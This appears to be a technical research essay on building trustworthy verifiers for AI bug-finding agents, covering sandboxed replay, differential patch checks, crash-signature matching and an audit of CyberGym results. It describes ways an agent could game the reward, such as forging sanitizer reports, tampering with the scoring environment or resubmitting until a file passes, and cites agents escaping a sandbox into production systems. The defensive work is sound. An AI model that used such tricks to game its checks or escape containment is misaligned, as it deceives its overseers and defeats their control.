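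## How is a submitted crash checked outside the agent's workspace?

If the verifier runs on a machine the agent can't reach, the agent can influence it only through the file it submits. That file can still be dangerous, because the verifier feeds it to a program with known memory errors. *Cheap to Hypothesize, Costly to Verify* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites a July 2026 incident in which agents in an internal evaluation exploited a previously unknown bug, escaped their sandbox and reached the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A clean replay therefore has to contain any exploit in the file as well as produce the right verdict.

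### The replay step by step

For the image library, a clean replay would go like this:

1. The verifier stops the agent's processes and copies the submitted file out of the workspace. It accepts only a regular file within the size limit. An agent could otherwise submit a symbolic link, a file that merely points to another path, and a verifier that followed the link on its own disk might fetch the stored reproducer.
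2. It starts a fresh sandbox from a pinned image. An image is the packaged set of files from which a container starts. Pinning means requesting it by a hash of its contents, because a publisher can move a label such as `latest` to a different version at any time.
3. The sandbox holds a build of the target that the designer compiled from untouched source.
4. The verifier sets the command line, the sanitizer options, and the time and memory limits itself. It copies no environment variables from the workspace.
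5. It runs the harness on the file under an ordinary user account, with no network connection.
6. It reads the result through a channel that the target's own output cannot imitate.
7. It repeats steps 2 to 6 in new sandboxes and counts the crashes.
8. It stores the file, the reports and the verdict elsewhere, then destroys the sandboxes.

With Docker, a widely used program for running containers, a single command covers most of this:

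```
docker run --rm --network none --read-only --tmpfs /tmp \
  --user 1000 --memory 4g \
  -v /jobs/8841/input:/in:ro -v /jobs/8841/log:/log \
  -e ASAN_OPTIONS=exitcode=86:log_path=/log/q7f3a91c2 \
  image-library@sha256:4be1...09d7 \
  timeout 60 /out/parse_image_harness /in/answer
```

The string after `sha256:` pins the image. The `--read-only` flag stops the target from changing the files around it. Some harnesses write the input to a file before parsing it, so `--tmpfs /tmp` adds a temporary folder that disappears with the container.

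In a study of whether decoy code can waste a bug finder's time, Zhang and colleagues use a server that copies each input into a fresh container with no network, a memory limit and a timeout. A separate verifier later replays every saved input, which takes little compute and exposes crashes that depended on the first machine. Ding and Wu also replayed every declared file after the agent's run, disregarding the results the agent had seen during it.

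DARPA added a slower stage to its competition, in which automated tools and human reviewers could examine submissions after a round ended. Human review is too slow to use before assigning rewards in a training run, but if the run saves the submitted files, reviewers can examine a sample later and find out which wrong answers were rewarded.

### Reading the result

The verifier can't rely on what the target prints, because an agent can hide a fake ASan report in an image comment. The exit status is harder to fake, since the operating system passes it directly to the process that started the target. But it is ambiguous, because a library may call `exit(1)` on any malformed image, and 1 is also ASan's default exit code. The command above therefore changes ASan's exit code to 86, which the image library never uses.

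The `log_path` option makes ASan write its report to a separate file. The verifier picks a random name for this file on each replay, after the agent has submitted, so the agent can't place a forged report there even if the target writes files under names taken from its input, as an archive program does. The verifier accepts a crash only if the exit status is 86 and the file contains a complete report. A fake comment fails both checks because the image parses normally, so the program exits with 0 and ASan never creates the file.

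This protection weakens when the submitted file can run code inside the target. A script for an interpreter may be able to read the random name from the environment variables, write a fake report under that name and exit with 86. For a target like V8, the designer has to remove the test shell functions that allow this. An input that takes full control of a C program could forge the result in the same way, although an agent that manages this has found some serious bug.

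Sanitizer options can also change which crash the verifier receives. UBSan, for example, prints a message and lets the program continue unless the designer sets it to stop. ASan has one option that caps the size of a single allocation and another that sets what happens above the cap. If the cap is 2 GB and an image declares a width of three billion pixels, one setting makes ASan stop the program at `malloc` and report that the request was too large. Under the other, `malloc` returns a null pointer, the row decoder writes through it, and ASan reports an invalid write in `decode_row`. The reference bug is in that function, so a verifier that compared only function names would accept the file.

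The replay can also fail. When Docker cannot start a container, `docker run` exits with status 125, so a verifier that treats every non-zero status as a crash would reward the failed replay. During one of Xiaomi's training runs, a failure in Kubernetes, the software that manages containers across many machines, crashed the containers for the cybersecurity tasks and forced a restart. Xiaomi restarted another run after its grader became unreachable over the network.

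A verifier needs a third outcome, "no verdict", for checks interrupted by infrastructure failures. If an outage hits 8 of 16 correct rollouts and the verifier scores them as 0, those eight get an advantage of −0.5. Ding and Wu reran attempts interrupted by server failures but kept those in which the agent itself had failed. A training run can do the same or exclude the affected rollouts from the update.

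### Rebuild the target or reuse a binary?

For step 3, a designer can either recompile the target for every submission (a clean rebuild) or compile it once and store the binary. If the agent could never write to the stored binary, rebuilding adds no protection against tampering. The choice then depends on the resources each method uses and the errors it introduces.

The table uses the earlier estimate for Xiaomi of about 1,000 bug-finding rollouts per step, which would come from about 63 tasks. It again assumes that each build takes ten minutes.

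| | Rebuild for every submission | Reuse one stored binary |
|---|---|---|
| Compile time | About 168 machine-hours per step | About 10 machine-hours, once |
| Drift | The compiler or a library can change between builds | The binary may not match the source the agent reads |
| Leftover files | Old compiled files can slip into the new build | Files from the build folder can stay in the image |

A mismatch between source and binary is hard to spot. Ding and Wu ran CyberGym's prebuilt binaries but reviewed its source archives, and they acknowledge that reading the source doesn't confirm that the two match. If the image library's binary were built from a commit after the fix, no rollout could succeed. Running the stored reproducer would reveal this, and Wang and colleagues ran theirs on both the vulnerable and the patched program before accepting a task.

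A smaller mismatch between the binary and the source, such as an older checksum formula in the binary, would pass that test. The stored reproducer has a checksum that suits the binary, so it still causes a crash, but every input an agent writes based on the source fails to do so. To the designer, the task would look too hard for any model. Giving the agent the verifier's binary, as in the protected folder described earlier, at least lets it discover the mismatch.

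Rebuilding a program can also change it. Many build scripts download the current version of a library, so the same script can produce a different program next month. A newer compiler may remove a faulty read whose result the program never uses, and then the crash no longer occurs. When Shi and colleagues assembled their benchmark, they rebuilt both versions of each remaining candidate and tried the stored input on both. This step removed about 15% of those candidates, in some cases because the input no longer behaved as expected.

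Build tools usually skip any source file whose compiled version looks up to date, so a stale `row.o` left in the source folder can survive a rebuild the designer believes is clean. Build folders may also hold old crash inputs, which reveal answers if the agent receives the same image.

For most bug-finding tasks, it is better to build the program once from a fresh copy of the source, inside a pinned image that already contains the compiler and libraries. The designer can store a hash of the build and occasionally rebuild to check that the hash still matches. Repair tasks need a new build for every submission because each submission changes the program.

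### What counts as a crash?

The simplest rule treats any non-zero exit status as a crash, and a stricter one also requires a complete sanitizer report. In the run that Ding and Wu audited, every status counted as a crash except 0 and 300, CyberGym's timeout code. Of the 1,435 final inputs that crashed the vulnerable program, 15 produced no valid sanitizer report, mostly because of failed assertions or exhausted memory. Ten of the 15 also passed the differential check. Ding and Wu recorded the 15 as "insufficient evidence" rather than as misses, since a failed assertion can come from the reference bug. Requiring a report would have removed at most ten correct passes out of 1,286. That seems an acceptable loss in training, where an agent might otherwise learn to trigger harmless error exits.

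Timeouts, memory exhaustion and failed assertions need an explicit policy, because they depend partly on limits and build settings that the designer chose. Processing a large image can time out on a slow machine. An assertion stops the program when a condition is false, which may be the intended safeguard, and many release builds leave assertions out. Zhang and colleagues count sanitizer reports, segmentation faults and aborts, but not timeouts, killed processes or memory leaks. DARPA dropped its semifinal rule that a sanitizer had to cause the crash. A strict policy may exclude fewer bugs than it appears to. In the CyberGym task whose stored report is an out-of-memory error, GLM-5.3 triggered the same bug with a different length value and got a proper ASan report. The task text should state the policy, so that the agent doesn't submit a file that the verifier will refuse.

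### Crashes that come and go

Xiaomi wants a verifier that doubles as a training reward to be accurate, deterministic and light on compute. Unstable crashes, which occur on only some runs, make it hard to meet all three requirements. They usually result from something that varies between runs, such as thread execution order, the memory addresses the operating system assigns, or the contents of uninitialised memory. For example, a program might read a pixel at an offset taken from the input file. If the offset is large, the address may fall in a redzone on one run, where ASan reports the error, and inside another live object on the next, where it does not.

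Public bug collections contain such cases. Meta built AutoPatchBench, a benchmark for automated repair, from ARVO, which then held over 5,000 bugs. Its team found that some ARVO crashes did not reproduce consistently and that others came without a stack trace. It kept a bug only if it met several conditions, among them:

- the vulnerable and the fixed containers both built without error;
- the crash reproduced consistently in the vulnerable container, with a valid stack trace;
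- the crash was gone in the fixed container;
- the fixed code survived a fuzzing test without new crashes.

Only 136 bugs remained, but this doesn't show how common unstable crashes are, because the conditions on the fix may have removed many of the others. When Meta compared a model's repair with the developers' own, it also ran each input three times and ignored any values that changed between runs.

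A verifier that replays an input three times can require one, two or three crashes. If each replay crashes independently with probability $p$, the chances that the input passes are

$$1-(1-p)^3, \qquad 3p^2(1-p)+p^3, \qquad p^3$$

| Chance of a crash in one replay | 1 of 3 required | 2 of 3 required | 3 of 3 required |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 99.99% | 99.3% | 85.7% |
| 60% | 93.6% | 64.8% | 21.6% |
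| 10% | 27.1% | 2.8% | 0.1% |
| 2% | 5.9% | 0.1% | below 0.001% |

An input that crashes 60% of the time almost always passes under the loosest rule and usually fails under the strictest. Suppose all 16 rollouts in a group submit that same file. If the verifier requires three crashes, perhaps 3 rollouts pass and get an advantage of +0.81, while the other 13 get −0.19. If it requires one, about 15 pass and get +0.06 each, while the other gets −0.94. Because the submissions are identical, these differences in advantage reflect only luck, and so does the resulting update. Rewarding each rollout in proportion to the share of its replays that crashed would reduce the differences but not remove them.

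The bottom row of the table covers accidental rewards. If a faulty machine crashes on 2% of runs whatever the input, a worthless file has about a 6% chance of earning the reward under the loosest rule and a negligible chance under the strictest.

The strict rule, which requires a crash in all three replays, also encourages agents to make their crashes reliable. Suppose a race between two threads crashes the program in one run in ten. If the agent can repeat the sequence that provokes the race 30 times within one file, the chance of a crash per run rises to about 96%, and the file passes the strict rule 88% of the time. Without the repetition, the file would almost never pass the strict rule, and would pass the loosest rule, which requires one crash in three replays, 27% of the time.

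A designer can remove some of the variation between runs by fixing random seeds, switching off address randomisation and running the target on one processor core. Using one core may hide races that need two threads to run at the same moment. The agent's copy of the target should use the same settings, or the agent will find crashes that the verifier doesn't reproduce.

Pinning the container image doesn't pin the kernel, because containers use the kernel of the machine they run on. Programs built with older versions of ASan can fail at random during start-up if the kernel randomises addresses more widely than those versions support. A verifier that looked only at the exit status would then reward any file. To guard against this, the verifier can check on every machine that a valid image file doesn't crash the program and that the stored reproducer does. A machine that fails either check shouldn't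 score submissions.

The designer should test each reproducer repeatedly before training starts. Even after 20 crashes in 20 runs, the true crash rate could be as low as 86% at 95% confidence, and a reproducer with that rate would crash in all three replays only about 64% of the time. For tasks whose reproducers pass such a test, requiring a crash in each of three replays is probably the best rule. Bad submissions take little compute to reject, because the verifier can stop at the first replay that doesn't crash. It is better to leave out tasks with unstable reproducers, unless the designer wants to train agents on race conditions.

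### What clean replay blocks and what it cannot see

Clean replay blocks every change the agent makes in its workspace, including a process left running to interfere with the scoring.

But the replay doesn't show why the input crashes the program. An image with an empty comment produces the right exit status and a complete ASan report on all three replays. In the GLM-5.3 run, requiring only a crash on the vulnerable version would have passed 95.2% of the tasks. Ding and Wu judged that the inputs hit the intended bug in 80.1% of the tasks and attributed 213 of the crashing inputs to other defects. Those judgments came partly from a language model, and nobody has checked them independently. Running the input on the patched version as well would catch many of the 213.

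The replay also does not show where the input came from. If one agent works out the checksum and the overlong run from the source code, and another finds the same file in a folder of old test cases, both earn the reward because the bytes are identical.

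## Does a crash that disappears after the patch prove the right bug was found?

Clean replay does not show which defect caused a crash. The usual remedy is a differential check, which also runs the input on the patched version and expects no crash there. Passing this check shows only that some difference between the two builds stops the crash. Wang and colleagues therefore overstate the result when they write that an input passing it in CyberGym reproduces the specific vulnerability the patch addresses. The security vendor TrendAI (2026) makes the same claim about its own CyberGym score.

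### The differential check on the image library

Let $B_0$ be the verifier's vulnerable build, as before, and $B_1$ the fixed one. Let $c(x, B)$ equal 1 if the file $x$ crashes build $B$ in a clean replay, and 0 if it does not. The differential check is then

$$D(x) = c(x, B_0)\,\bigl(1 - c(x, B_1)\bigr)$$

A file passes when $D(x) = 1$. How well this identifies the bug depends on what separates $B_1$ from $B_0$.

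Suppose the designer of the image-library task could choose among three fixed builds. The first adds a correct length check to the row decoder and changes nothing else. The second has the same check, but also contains a repair to the comment parser that another developer happened to make that week. In the third, the developer who fixed the row decoder got the check slightly wrong:

```c
if (count > width - out) return ERR_ROW;   /* complete: compares with the space left */
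if (count > width)       return ERR_ROW;   /* incomplete: compares with the whole row */
```

For an image 16 pixels wide, three submissions would fare as follows.

| Submitted file | Vulnerable build | Complete check only | Complete check and comment repair | Incomplete check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One run of 20 | Crash | No crash, passes | No crash, passes | No crash, passes |
| Two runs of 12 | Crash | No crash, passes | No crash, passes | Crash, fails |
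| Empty comment | Crash | Crash, fails | No crash, passes | Crash, fails |

Only the first fixed build gives the right verdict on all three files. The second gives a false accept on the empty comment. The third gives a false reject on the file with two runs of 12. The first run leaves four bytes free, so the second writes eight bytes past the end, but the incomplete check allows it because 12 is less than 16. If the stored reproducer uses a single run of 20, it stops crashing under the incomplete fix, so OSS-Fuzz would consider the bug closed.

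An unstable crash can pass the check by luck. Suppose an off-target crash occurs on a share $p$ of runs in both builds. With one run on each build, the file passes with probability $p(1-p)$, which can reach 25%. Requiring three crashes out of three on the vulnerable build and running the fixed build once gives $p^3(1-p)$, which peaks at about 10.5%. If the verifier also runs the fixed build three times and rejects the file after any crash, the maximum falls to 1.6%. Timeouts on the fixed build also need care, because a program that ran out of time might have crashed a second later. The run that Ding and Wu audited counted timeouts as "no crash".

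### How CyberGym finds the patch

OSS-Fuzz picks up project updates daily, so when a reproducer stops crashing, the fix should be among the last day's commits. Wang and colleagues search those commits by running the reproducer on the middle one. If it still crashes, the fix came later; otherwise, the fix is that commit or an earlier one. They repeat this on the remaining commits, so a day with 16 commits takes four tests. They treat the first commit on which the reproducer no longer crashes as the patch.

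The search finds the commit that stopped one particular file from crashing, which is usually the fix. But if a developer changed the image format's four-byte signature on the day the search covers, the old reproducer would fail at the first step and never reach the row decoder. The search would then pick the signature change, even though the overflow was still there. Because CyberGym's task descriptions come from the commit message, the task's description would also be wrong, and it would match the wrong patch.

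Some of ARVO's records list the wrong commit as the fix. For one bug in QEMU, a program that emulates whole computers, the crash record describes a use of freed memory in an emulated network card, but the listed commit changes how QEMU calculates where to load a program in memory.

The two builds can also differ by much more than a single commit. Wijayadi, Xiao and colleagues (2026) made 100 tasks from CyberGym's bugs for *CyberBinGym* and measured the full difference between the vulnerable and fixed source. The median was 1,003 changed lines across about 30 files, compared with seven lines for CyberGym's median patch. The figures aren't strictly comparable, since the 100 tasks lean towards complex cases, but a difference that large could easily include unrelated fixes.

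### Why the fixed build has to stay hidden

An agent that has the fixed build can compare it with the vulnerable build to see where the code changed. It can also run the differential check itself before submitting.

Wijayadi and colleagues measured how much access to the patched program helps agents that get compiled programs without source code or a description. On 20 tasks, OpenAI's Codex agent, running GPT-5.6, produced valid crashing inputs for 11 when it had only the vulnerable program and for 18 when it had both versions. Comparing the two pointed the agent to the changed code, and running the patched program let it confirm that an input crashed only the vulnerable version. An agent with the source code and a description would probably gain less from the comparison, but it would gain just as much from being able to check its inputs against the patched program.

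The environment must also hide the verdict, or the guessing agent from the earlier example could submit files until one passed. *CyberFactory* (2026) describes the verdict and the sanitizer trace as feedback an agent can use to revise each candidate without human supervision. That feedback is suitable for reproducing a known bug, but not for a training environment.

Ding and Wu told the agent in its prompt that the fixed version was secret and not to try to access it. They also disabled the web tools, which matters more than the instruction because the fixes to open-source projects are public.

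### What the CyberGym audit examined

Ding and Wu audited separately whether each task's materials are consistent and whether submitted files trigger the intended bug. In both audits, they treated the defect behind the stored crash report as the reference bug.

The language model deepseek-flash labeled the materials of all 1,507 tasks after reading each task's description, crash report, patch and both source versions. It did this in two separate rounds with the same prompt, and the labels matched on 1,400 tasks. Two experts independently re-examined each of the other 107, and a third decided where they differed. Two reviewers per task, who had not seen the labels, then checked 90 of the 1,400. They overturned two labels, both of which had wrongly marked a task as inconsistent.

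After those corrections, 338 tasks (22.4%) had inconsistent materials. In 205 of them, a defect that fits the description is still present in the fixed version. For 27 of the 205, the fix is sound but the description is broad enough to cover a second defect. For the other 178, the fix is incomplete:

- In 89 tasks, the new bounds check is too weak. An example is htslib, a library for genetic sequence data, where the patch rejects positions below zero, but the code subtracts one before using the position as an index, so a position of zero still reads memory before the array.
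- In 44 tasks, the program contains a second copy of the faulty code that nobody fixed.
- In 45 tasks, developers fixed one branch of the code and left a parallel branch with the same fault.

In another 110 tasks, the description and the patch agree with each other but concern a different defect from the one in the crash report. Of the remaining 23, 14 have a misleading description and 9 have an unrelated patch.

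Ding and Wu took every final submitted file from the GLM-5.3 run that crashed the vulnerable version. Of these, 1,286 had also passed the differential check. To decide which bug each file had hit, they accepted files whose crash signature matched the reference report and sent almost all the rest to deepseek-flash. They gave the model the run reports and both source versions, but not the description or the patch, and asked it to judge whether the two crashes shared a cause, such as the same missing check or the same source of uninitialised data.

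### What the audit found

Ding and Wu's procedure classified 89 of the 1,286 passes as off-target and left the 10 without a valid sanitizer report undecided. These 99 passes account for the drop from 85.3% to 78.8%.

| Task materials | Tasks | Passed the differential check | Passes judged off-target | Score when only hits count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No inconsistency found | 1,169 | 1,052 | 39 (3.7%) | 86.3% |
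| A matching defect remains in the fixed version | 205 | 147 | 19 (12.9%) | 61.5% |
| Description and patch point to another defect | 110 | 70 | 28 (40.0%) | 34.5% |
| Misleading description | 14 | 9 | 3 (33.3%) | 42.9% |
| Unrelated patch | 9 | 8 | 0 | 88.9% |
| All tasks | 1,507 | 1,286 | 89 (6.9%) | 78.8% |

The 39 off-target passes in the first row are the clearest evidence against the differential check, because nothing in those tasks would have misled the agent. The 28 in the third row are harder to interpret. A Level 1 agent sees the description but not the crash report, so a file that triggers the described defect is a reasonable answer. Ding and Wu didn't read the transcripts to check whether this happened. They recommend that benchmarks specify whether the target is the bug behind the crash report or any bug that fits the description. Training environments need to specify this too,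 since otherwise agents lose reward for following the task text.

The check also refused 149 files because they crashed both versions. According to the review, it correctly refused 124 of these, which came from other defects, but 20 hit the reference bug and five were undecided. When the files that passed are included, the check stopped roughly 58% of the off-target crashes (124 of 213), letting 89 through, and refused about 1.7% of the files that hit the reference bug (20 of 1,207).

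I would trust the direction of these results more than the exact rates, which come from a single run of a single model and depend on unvalidated verdicts. Crashes with matching signatures can come from different bugs, and the reviewing model can wrongly merge or separate causes. The two rounds on the materials used the same model and prompt, so they could share mistakes. The blind review found no errors among the 40 sampled tasks with no reported inconsistency, but that only rules out an error rate above about 7.5% at 95% confidence, or about 85 tasks in the group they came from. The audit also used the patch to help identify the reference bug while checking whether that patch was right.

 

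### Three cases

HarfBuzz is a library that turns text and font files into positioned letters. In task arvo-12312, the reference bug is a heap overflow in the code that reads `mort` tables, an Apple format for substituting one letter shape for another. The differential check accepted GLM-5.3's submission, a font file, although it could not have triggered this bug:

1. The font contains no `mort` table, nor the newer `morx` version, so the faulty code has nothing to read.
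2. It does contain data for a different part of the library, the parser for CFF, a format for letter outlines. That parser looks up a subroutine by a number from the file without checking the number, and the vulnerable version crashes there.
3. Between the vulnerable and the fixed version, HarfBuzz's developers had also repaired that lookup, in a commit unrelated to the `mort` bug.
4. The fixed version therefore reads the font without crashing, and the file passes.

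Ding and Wu found this task's materials consistent, so the error comes entirely from the unrelated repair. This is the same problem as the empty comment in the image library example, but in a real project.

A model can also find the right bug and score zero, as GLM-5.3 did on task arvo-3498. The task uses rawspeed, a library that decodes raw photographs from cameras. The decoder predicts each pixel from a reference pixel elsewhere in the row, and near the end of a row the reference can fall outside it. The code has one branch for red and blue pixels and another for green. The patch added an end-of-row check to the red and blue branch only, and a later commit extended it to both. GLM-5.3's file crashed the vulnerable version at the location in the reference report. It then crashed the fixed version in the same function, which fits the unchecked green branch, and so it failed the test.

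Wang and colleagues ran into this problem when they built CyberGym. Their agents' files crashed fixed versions 759 times, and manual inspection of the most similar crashes uncovered 18 incomplete patches. Thirty-five of the files also crashed the latest release of the program, which led to nine previously unknown bugs. A differential reward would have given no credit for any of these discoveries.

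A third case, from *CyberBinGym*, concerns whether a crash is useful for building an exploit. In task 27851, the decoder for one type of network action in Open vSwitch, a software network switch, keeps a pointer into a buffer. When the buffer grows and moves, the decoder writes through the old pointer into freed memory. Codex found this bug and turned it into a working exploit. An agent running Kimi K3 focused on a different action, whose code path ends in a failed assertion, and never exploited the program. Wijayadi and colleagues note that the differential check depends only on how the program exits, so a pass can reinforce a hypothesis that does not lead to an exploit. Rewarding that pass in training would also reinforce the hypothesis in the model's weights.

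### Is the check good enough for a training reward?

Xiaomi decided that a crash disappearing after the patch does not prove the right bug was found. According to its report, this test rejects correct inputs when the patch is incomplete, unrelated changes between the two commits flip its verdicts, and either error corrupts the training gradient. Xiaomi instead compares the crash type and location with the reference report, but this rule also produces errors.

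The objection is stronger than the 6.9% figure suggests, because that figure comes from a model that usually finds the right bug. Suppose a policy early in training hits the reference bug in 20% of its rollouts and submits an off-target crash in 40%. If the check accepted each kind of crash at the same rate as it did for GLM-5.3, about 36% of rollouts would earn the reward, and 46% of those would be off-target. The real share could be higher or lower, since a weak policy would probably submit shallower crashes, and some shallow bugs survive for years and are present in both versions.

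The errors also repeat, whereas random mistakes in the reward tend to average out over many rollouts. The HarfBuzz task rewards the same wrong font every time it comes up, so more rollouts reinforce that answer.

There is still a good case for the check. It needs only one more run of a stored program, with no model call, and for a stable crash it returns the same verdict every time. It accepts the reference bug however the crash shows up, whether in the expected function or three calls later. If the audit's verdicts hold, the check was right about at least 92% of the files it accepted for GLM-5.3. The audit's procedure is better at telling bugs apart, but it relies on a language model for the difficult cases, and Xiaomi rejected model judges because they gave different verdicts on the same input. Such a judge is better suited to auditing a sample of rewarded files afterward.

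The differential check is probably worth keeping as one condition among several, provided the designer repairs the fixed builds first.

### Narrower gaps and complete fixes

The most direct repair is to make the two builds differ only by the fix. The designer applies the patch alone to the vulnerable source and compiles the result, instead of using a later version of the project. In the image library, the comment parser would then be identical in both builds, so the empty comment would crash both and fail the check. In HarfBuzz, the CFF lookup would stay broken in both.

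A build made this way allows three useful tests before training:

- The stored reproducer should crash the vulnerable build and not the fixed one. If the patch belongs to another bug, the reproducer will normally still crash, and the designer learns that the task is broken.
- Known off-target crashes, collected from earlier rollouts, should crash both builds. One that crashes only the vulnerable build reveals an unrelated fix.
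- Variations on the reproducer should not crash the fixed build. If two runs of 12 still overflow the row, the fix is incomplete.

A patch may depend on other recent changes, so it can't always be applied alone. A single commit can also contain several fixes. Wang and colleagues tried to exclude these by discarding commits whose messages described more than one fix.

Repairing an incomplete fix can again widen the gap between the vulnerable and fixed versions. For their 18 incomplete patches, Wang and colleagues replaced the fixed version with the first later version that fully resolved the bug. This prevents false rejects like the one in rawspeed, but any commit in between may include an unrelated fix that causes a new false accept. Ding and Wu warn about this and advise testing a repaired task with both target and non-target inputs. For rawspeed, adding only the missing check on the green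 branch would be safer.

A designer can also drop the doubtful tasks. Without the 338 inconsistent ones, 3.7% of GLM-5.3's passes would have been off-target instead of 6.9%. A training run would still have enough tasks, since Xiaomi counts tens of thousands of confirmed bugs in OSS-Fuzz. Dropping tasks is a bigger problem for a public benchmark, because its new scores would not be comparable with the old ones.

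### Why the errors matter more as scores rise

In August 2026, TrendAI reported a CyberGym score of 97.0% for its own system and 93.2% for the next one. That 3.8-point gap is smaller than the 6.6 points GLM-5.3 lost when only hits on the reference bug counted. depthfirst argues that mismatched materials and off-target inputs make the highest scores noisy, so the difference between 90% and 95% may reflect tuning to the benchmark more than real ability.

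A score of 97.0% means the system failed about 45 tasks. Even if all 45 were among the 338 with inconsistent materials, it must have passed at least 293 of those. Most of GLM-5.3's passes on such tasks were genuine, but about a fifth were off-target.

The same thing happens to the training signal. If the check wrongly refuses 1.7% of correct files, as in the audit, and we ignore its false accepts, then fewer than 2% of zero scores go to correct files when a policy finds the reference bug in half of its rollouts. When the policy finds the bug in 97% of them, real failures are rare, and about 35% of the zeros go to correct files. In a group where 15 of 16 rollouts pass, the one that fails gets an advantage of −0.94, the largest in magnitude in the group, and roughly one time in three that penalty would fall on an agent that had found the right bug.

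## Does matching the crash type and location identify the bug?

A verifier can ignore the patch and compare the submitted crash with the stored one. If both are heap-buffer-overflows in `decode_row`, they probably come from the same defect. The comparison uses the sanitizer report the clean replay already produced, so it needs no second build, and an incomplete fix can't distort it. But the report shows where the program failed, and the mistake that caused the failure may be somewhere else.

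### How a report becomes a signature

Crash signatures come from fuzzing, where one bug can produce thousands of crashing files and developers want a single report. ClusterFuzz's *Glossary*, which documents the Google system that runs OSS-Fuzz, defines a "crash state" as a signature taken from the stack trace to remove duplicates. Ding and Wu built the signatures for their CyberGym audit on this model, in four steps:

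1. Read the crash type from the header of the report, using a fixed list of error names and their aliases.
2. Pick the stack of the faulty access. A report can also contain the stacks where the program allocated or freed the block, and the procedure sets those aside.
3. Drop the frames that belong to the fuzzer, the sanitizer or system start-up code. If `decode_row` wrote its runs with `memset`, the top frame would be `__asan_memset`, ASan's replacement for that function, and every bad `memset` in the library would look alike.
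4. Strip addresses, offsets and line numbers, then keep the first $k$ frames, each as a file path and a full function name. An edit higher up in a file shifts line numbers, so they differ between versions for no useful reason.

For the image library, the two crashes come out like this:

| | Overlong run | Empty comment |
|---|---|---|
| Crash type | heap-buffer-overflow | SEGV (invalid memory access) |
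| Top project frame | `row.c`, `decode_row` | `comment.c`, `parse_comment` |
| Next project frame | `image.c`, `parse_image` | `image.c`, `parse_image` |

A submitted file $x$ matches the reference report if

$$M_k(x) = \mathbf{1}[\text{type}(x) = \text{type}_{\text{ref}}]\cdot\mathbf{1}[\text{frames}_k(x) = \text{frames}_{k,\text{ref}}]$$

equals 1. The empty comment fails on both counts, whatever the value of $k$.

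Removing the harness frames leaves only two frames, one short of the audit's setting of $k = 3$. Ding and Wu treat such a signature as incomplete and send the crash to a reviewer. Counting the harness as project code would supply the third frame. Ding and Wu advise designers to write explicit rules for the harness and for bundled copies of other libraries, because a filter that drops frames by name can hide a bug in that code.

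*Evaluating Fuzz Testing* (Klees, Ruef and colleagues, 2018) illustrates the trade-off in choosing $k$ with a small program. Two functions, `f` and `g`, both call `format`, which corrupts a string. `format` passes the string to `prepare`, which passes it to `output`, where the crash happens. With three frames, crashes that start from `f` and `g` correctly get the same signature, since there is only one bug. With five frames, they look like two bugs. With two frames, a separate bug in another function that corrupted strings before calling `prepare` would get the same signature as the bug in `format`. No value of $k$ suits every program, and *UNIFUZZ* (2020), a platform for comparing fuzzers, describes choosing the value with the fewest errors as a problem that is not completely solved.

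Implementations also differ in which details of the stack trace they compare. *The Art, Science, and Engineering of Fuzzing* (2018), a survey, describes a scheme with two hashes per crash, a coarse one made from function names and a fine one that adds line numbers and uses the whole stack. A designer who knows only that a system "matches the stack trace" therefore knows little about how strict it is.

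### Xiaomi's reward rule

Xiaomi uses the loosest version, $k = 1$. Its verifier uses string matching and accepts a file if the resulting crash has the same type and topmost project frame as the reference report. For the image library, the file must cause a heap-buffer-overflow in `decode_row`, whichever function called it.

The string comparison has to be exact, because a rule that accepted any frame containing `decode_row` would also accept `decode_row_header`. The comparison should also include the file path, since C programs can contain several private functions with the same name in different files.

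Xiaomi writes the task text from the same report the verifier uses, and states the exact crash type and the function where the crash must occur. Xiaomi criticises CyberGym's descriptions as often too broad, such as "buffer overflow in libxml2", or wrong. In 110 CyberGym tasks, the description and patch concern a different defect from the stored crash. Using one report for both the task text and the check avoids this mismatch, so an agent that follows the text is aiming for the crash that the verifier checks.

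Xiaomi judges crashes with a rule because crash reports are structured enough for one. It rejected language models as judges of crashes because their verdicts varied between runs. It does use model graders for other tasks, and grading took 12.7% of the compute in its larger training run. In coding tasks, those graders rank solutions that have already passed tests, and in office tasks they judge content that no simple rule can check.

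Xiaomi gives no error rate for the rule, and the results after training are weak evidence about the rule itself. The larger model scored 94.0% on CyberGym, up from 40.0% for its predecessor, but Xiaomi had first corrected CyberGym's flawed environments by the method it used for training, so the score is not comparable with GLM-5.3's 85.3%.

### What naming the function gives away

An agent that is told the function knows where to look in a program that may have hundreds of thousands of lines. In tests by Wang and colleagues, agents using GPT-4.1 solved 3.5% of CyberGym's tasks from the source code alone and about 9.4% with a text description. Adding the stack trace of the stored crash raised the rate well above that. Xiaomi's text reveals less than a full stack trace, which also shows the callers and line numbers, but for many bugs the function is the most useful part of the trace.

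The hint is stronger for some bugs than for others. In the image library, `decode_row` contains the missing check, so naming it locates the bug. In the program with `format` and `output`, the report names `output`, which doesn't contain the bug, so the agent still has to work backwards to find what corrupted the string. Some of CyberGym's ordinary descriptions also name the function. In one task that Wang and colleagues describe, the text named `ReadMNGImage` and the length that a certain chunk had to fall below, and the agent began by searching the source for those keywords.

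Naming the function also tells the agent the pass condition. Xiaomi gives the agent the compiled harness, so it can run a file, read the report and know whether the verifier will accept it. The rule that an agent must declare one file without seeing a verdict then has little effect. The guessing agent from the earlier example could make 20 crashing files, pick the one that fails in `decode_row`, and pass 88% of the time. This is a smaller loophole than leaking the result of a differential check, since the guesser has at least caused the described crash. Brute force also quickly stops working on deep bugs. Wang and colleagues cite a finding that fuzzers took a median of 324 days to reveal vulnerabilities in OSS-Fuzz projects.

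If the task description left out the function but the grader still checked it, agents would have to search for the bug, but the scoring would be unfair. In a large C program with dozens of reachable crashes, an agent told only to "find a heap overflow" could find a real one and score 0. Training a bug finder to search unfamiliar code probably requires some tasks that give less information and use a different reward rule.

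### How many correct files a strict rule refuses

The CyberGym audit gives the only large estimate of how often a crash signature fails to match even when the bug is the right one. A match on the crash type and the top three frames settled 782 of the 1,286 differential passes without further review. Ten had no valid sanitizer report, and the other 494 went to root-cause review, where 405 were judged to be the reference bug.

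According to the audit, 1,187 passes were on target, but 405 of them (34%) had no complete signature match. Requiring a three-frame match would have denied reward to about a third of the correct answers in this run.

That figure is probably too high for a rule like Xiaomi's. Every file that matches on three frames also matches on one, so a rule with $k = 1$ refuses fewer files. Some of the 405 may have had stacks too short for a complete signature, not a different signature, and Ding and Wu don't separate the two cases. GLM-5.3 also wasn't given the reference report and had no reason to steer its crash into a particular function, whereas Xiaomi's agents can check their crashes against the required function. The 405 verdicts are also unvalidated, and if a quarter of them were wrong, the share would fall to 28%.

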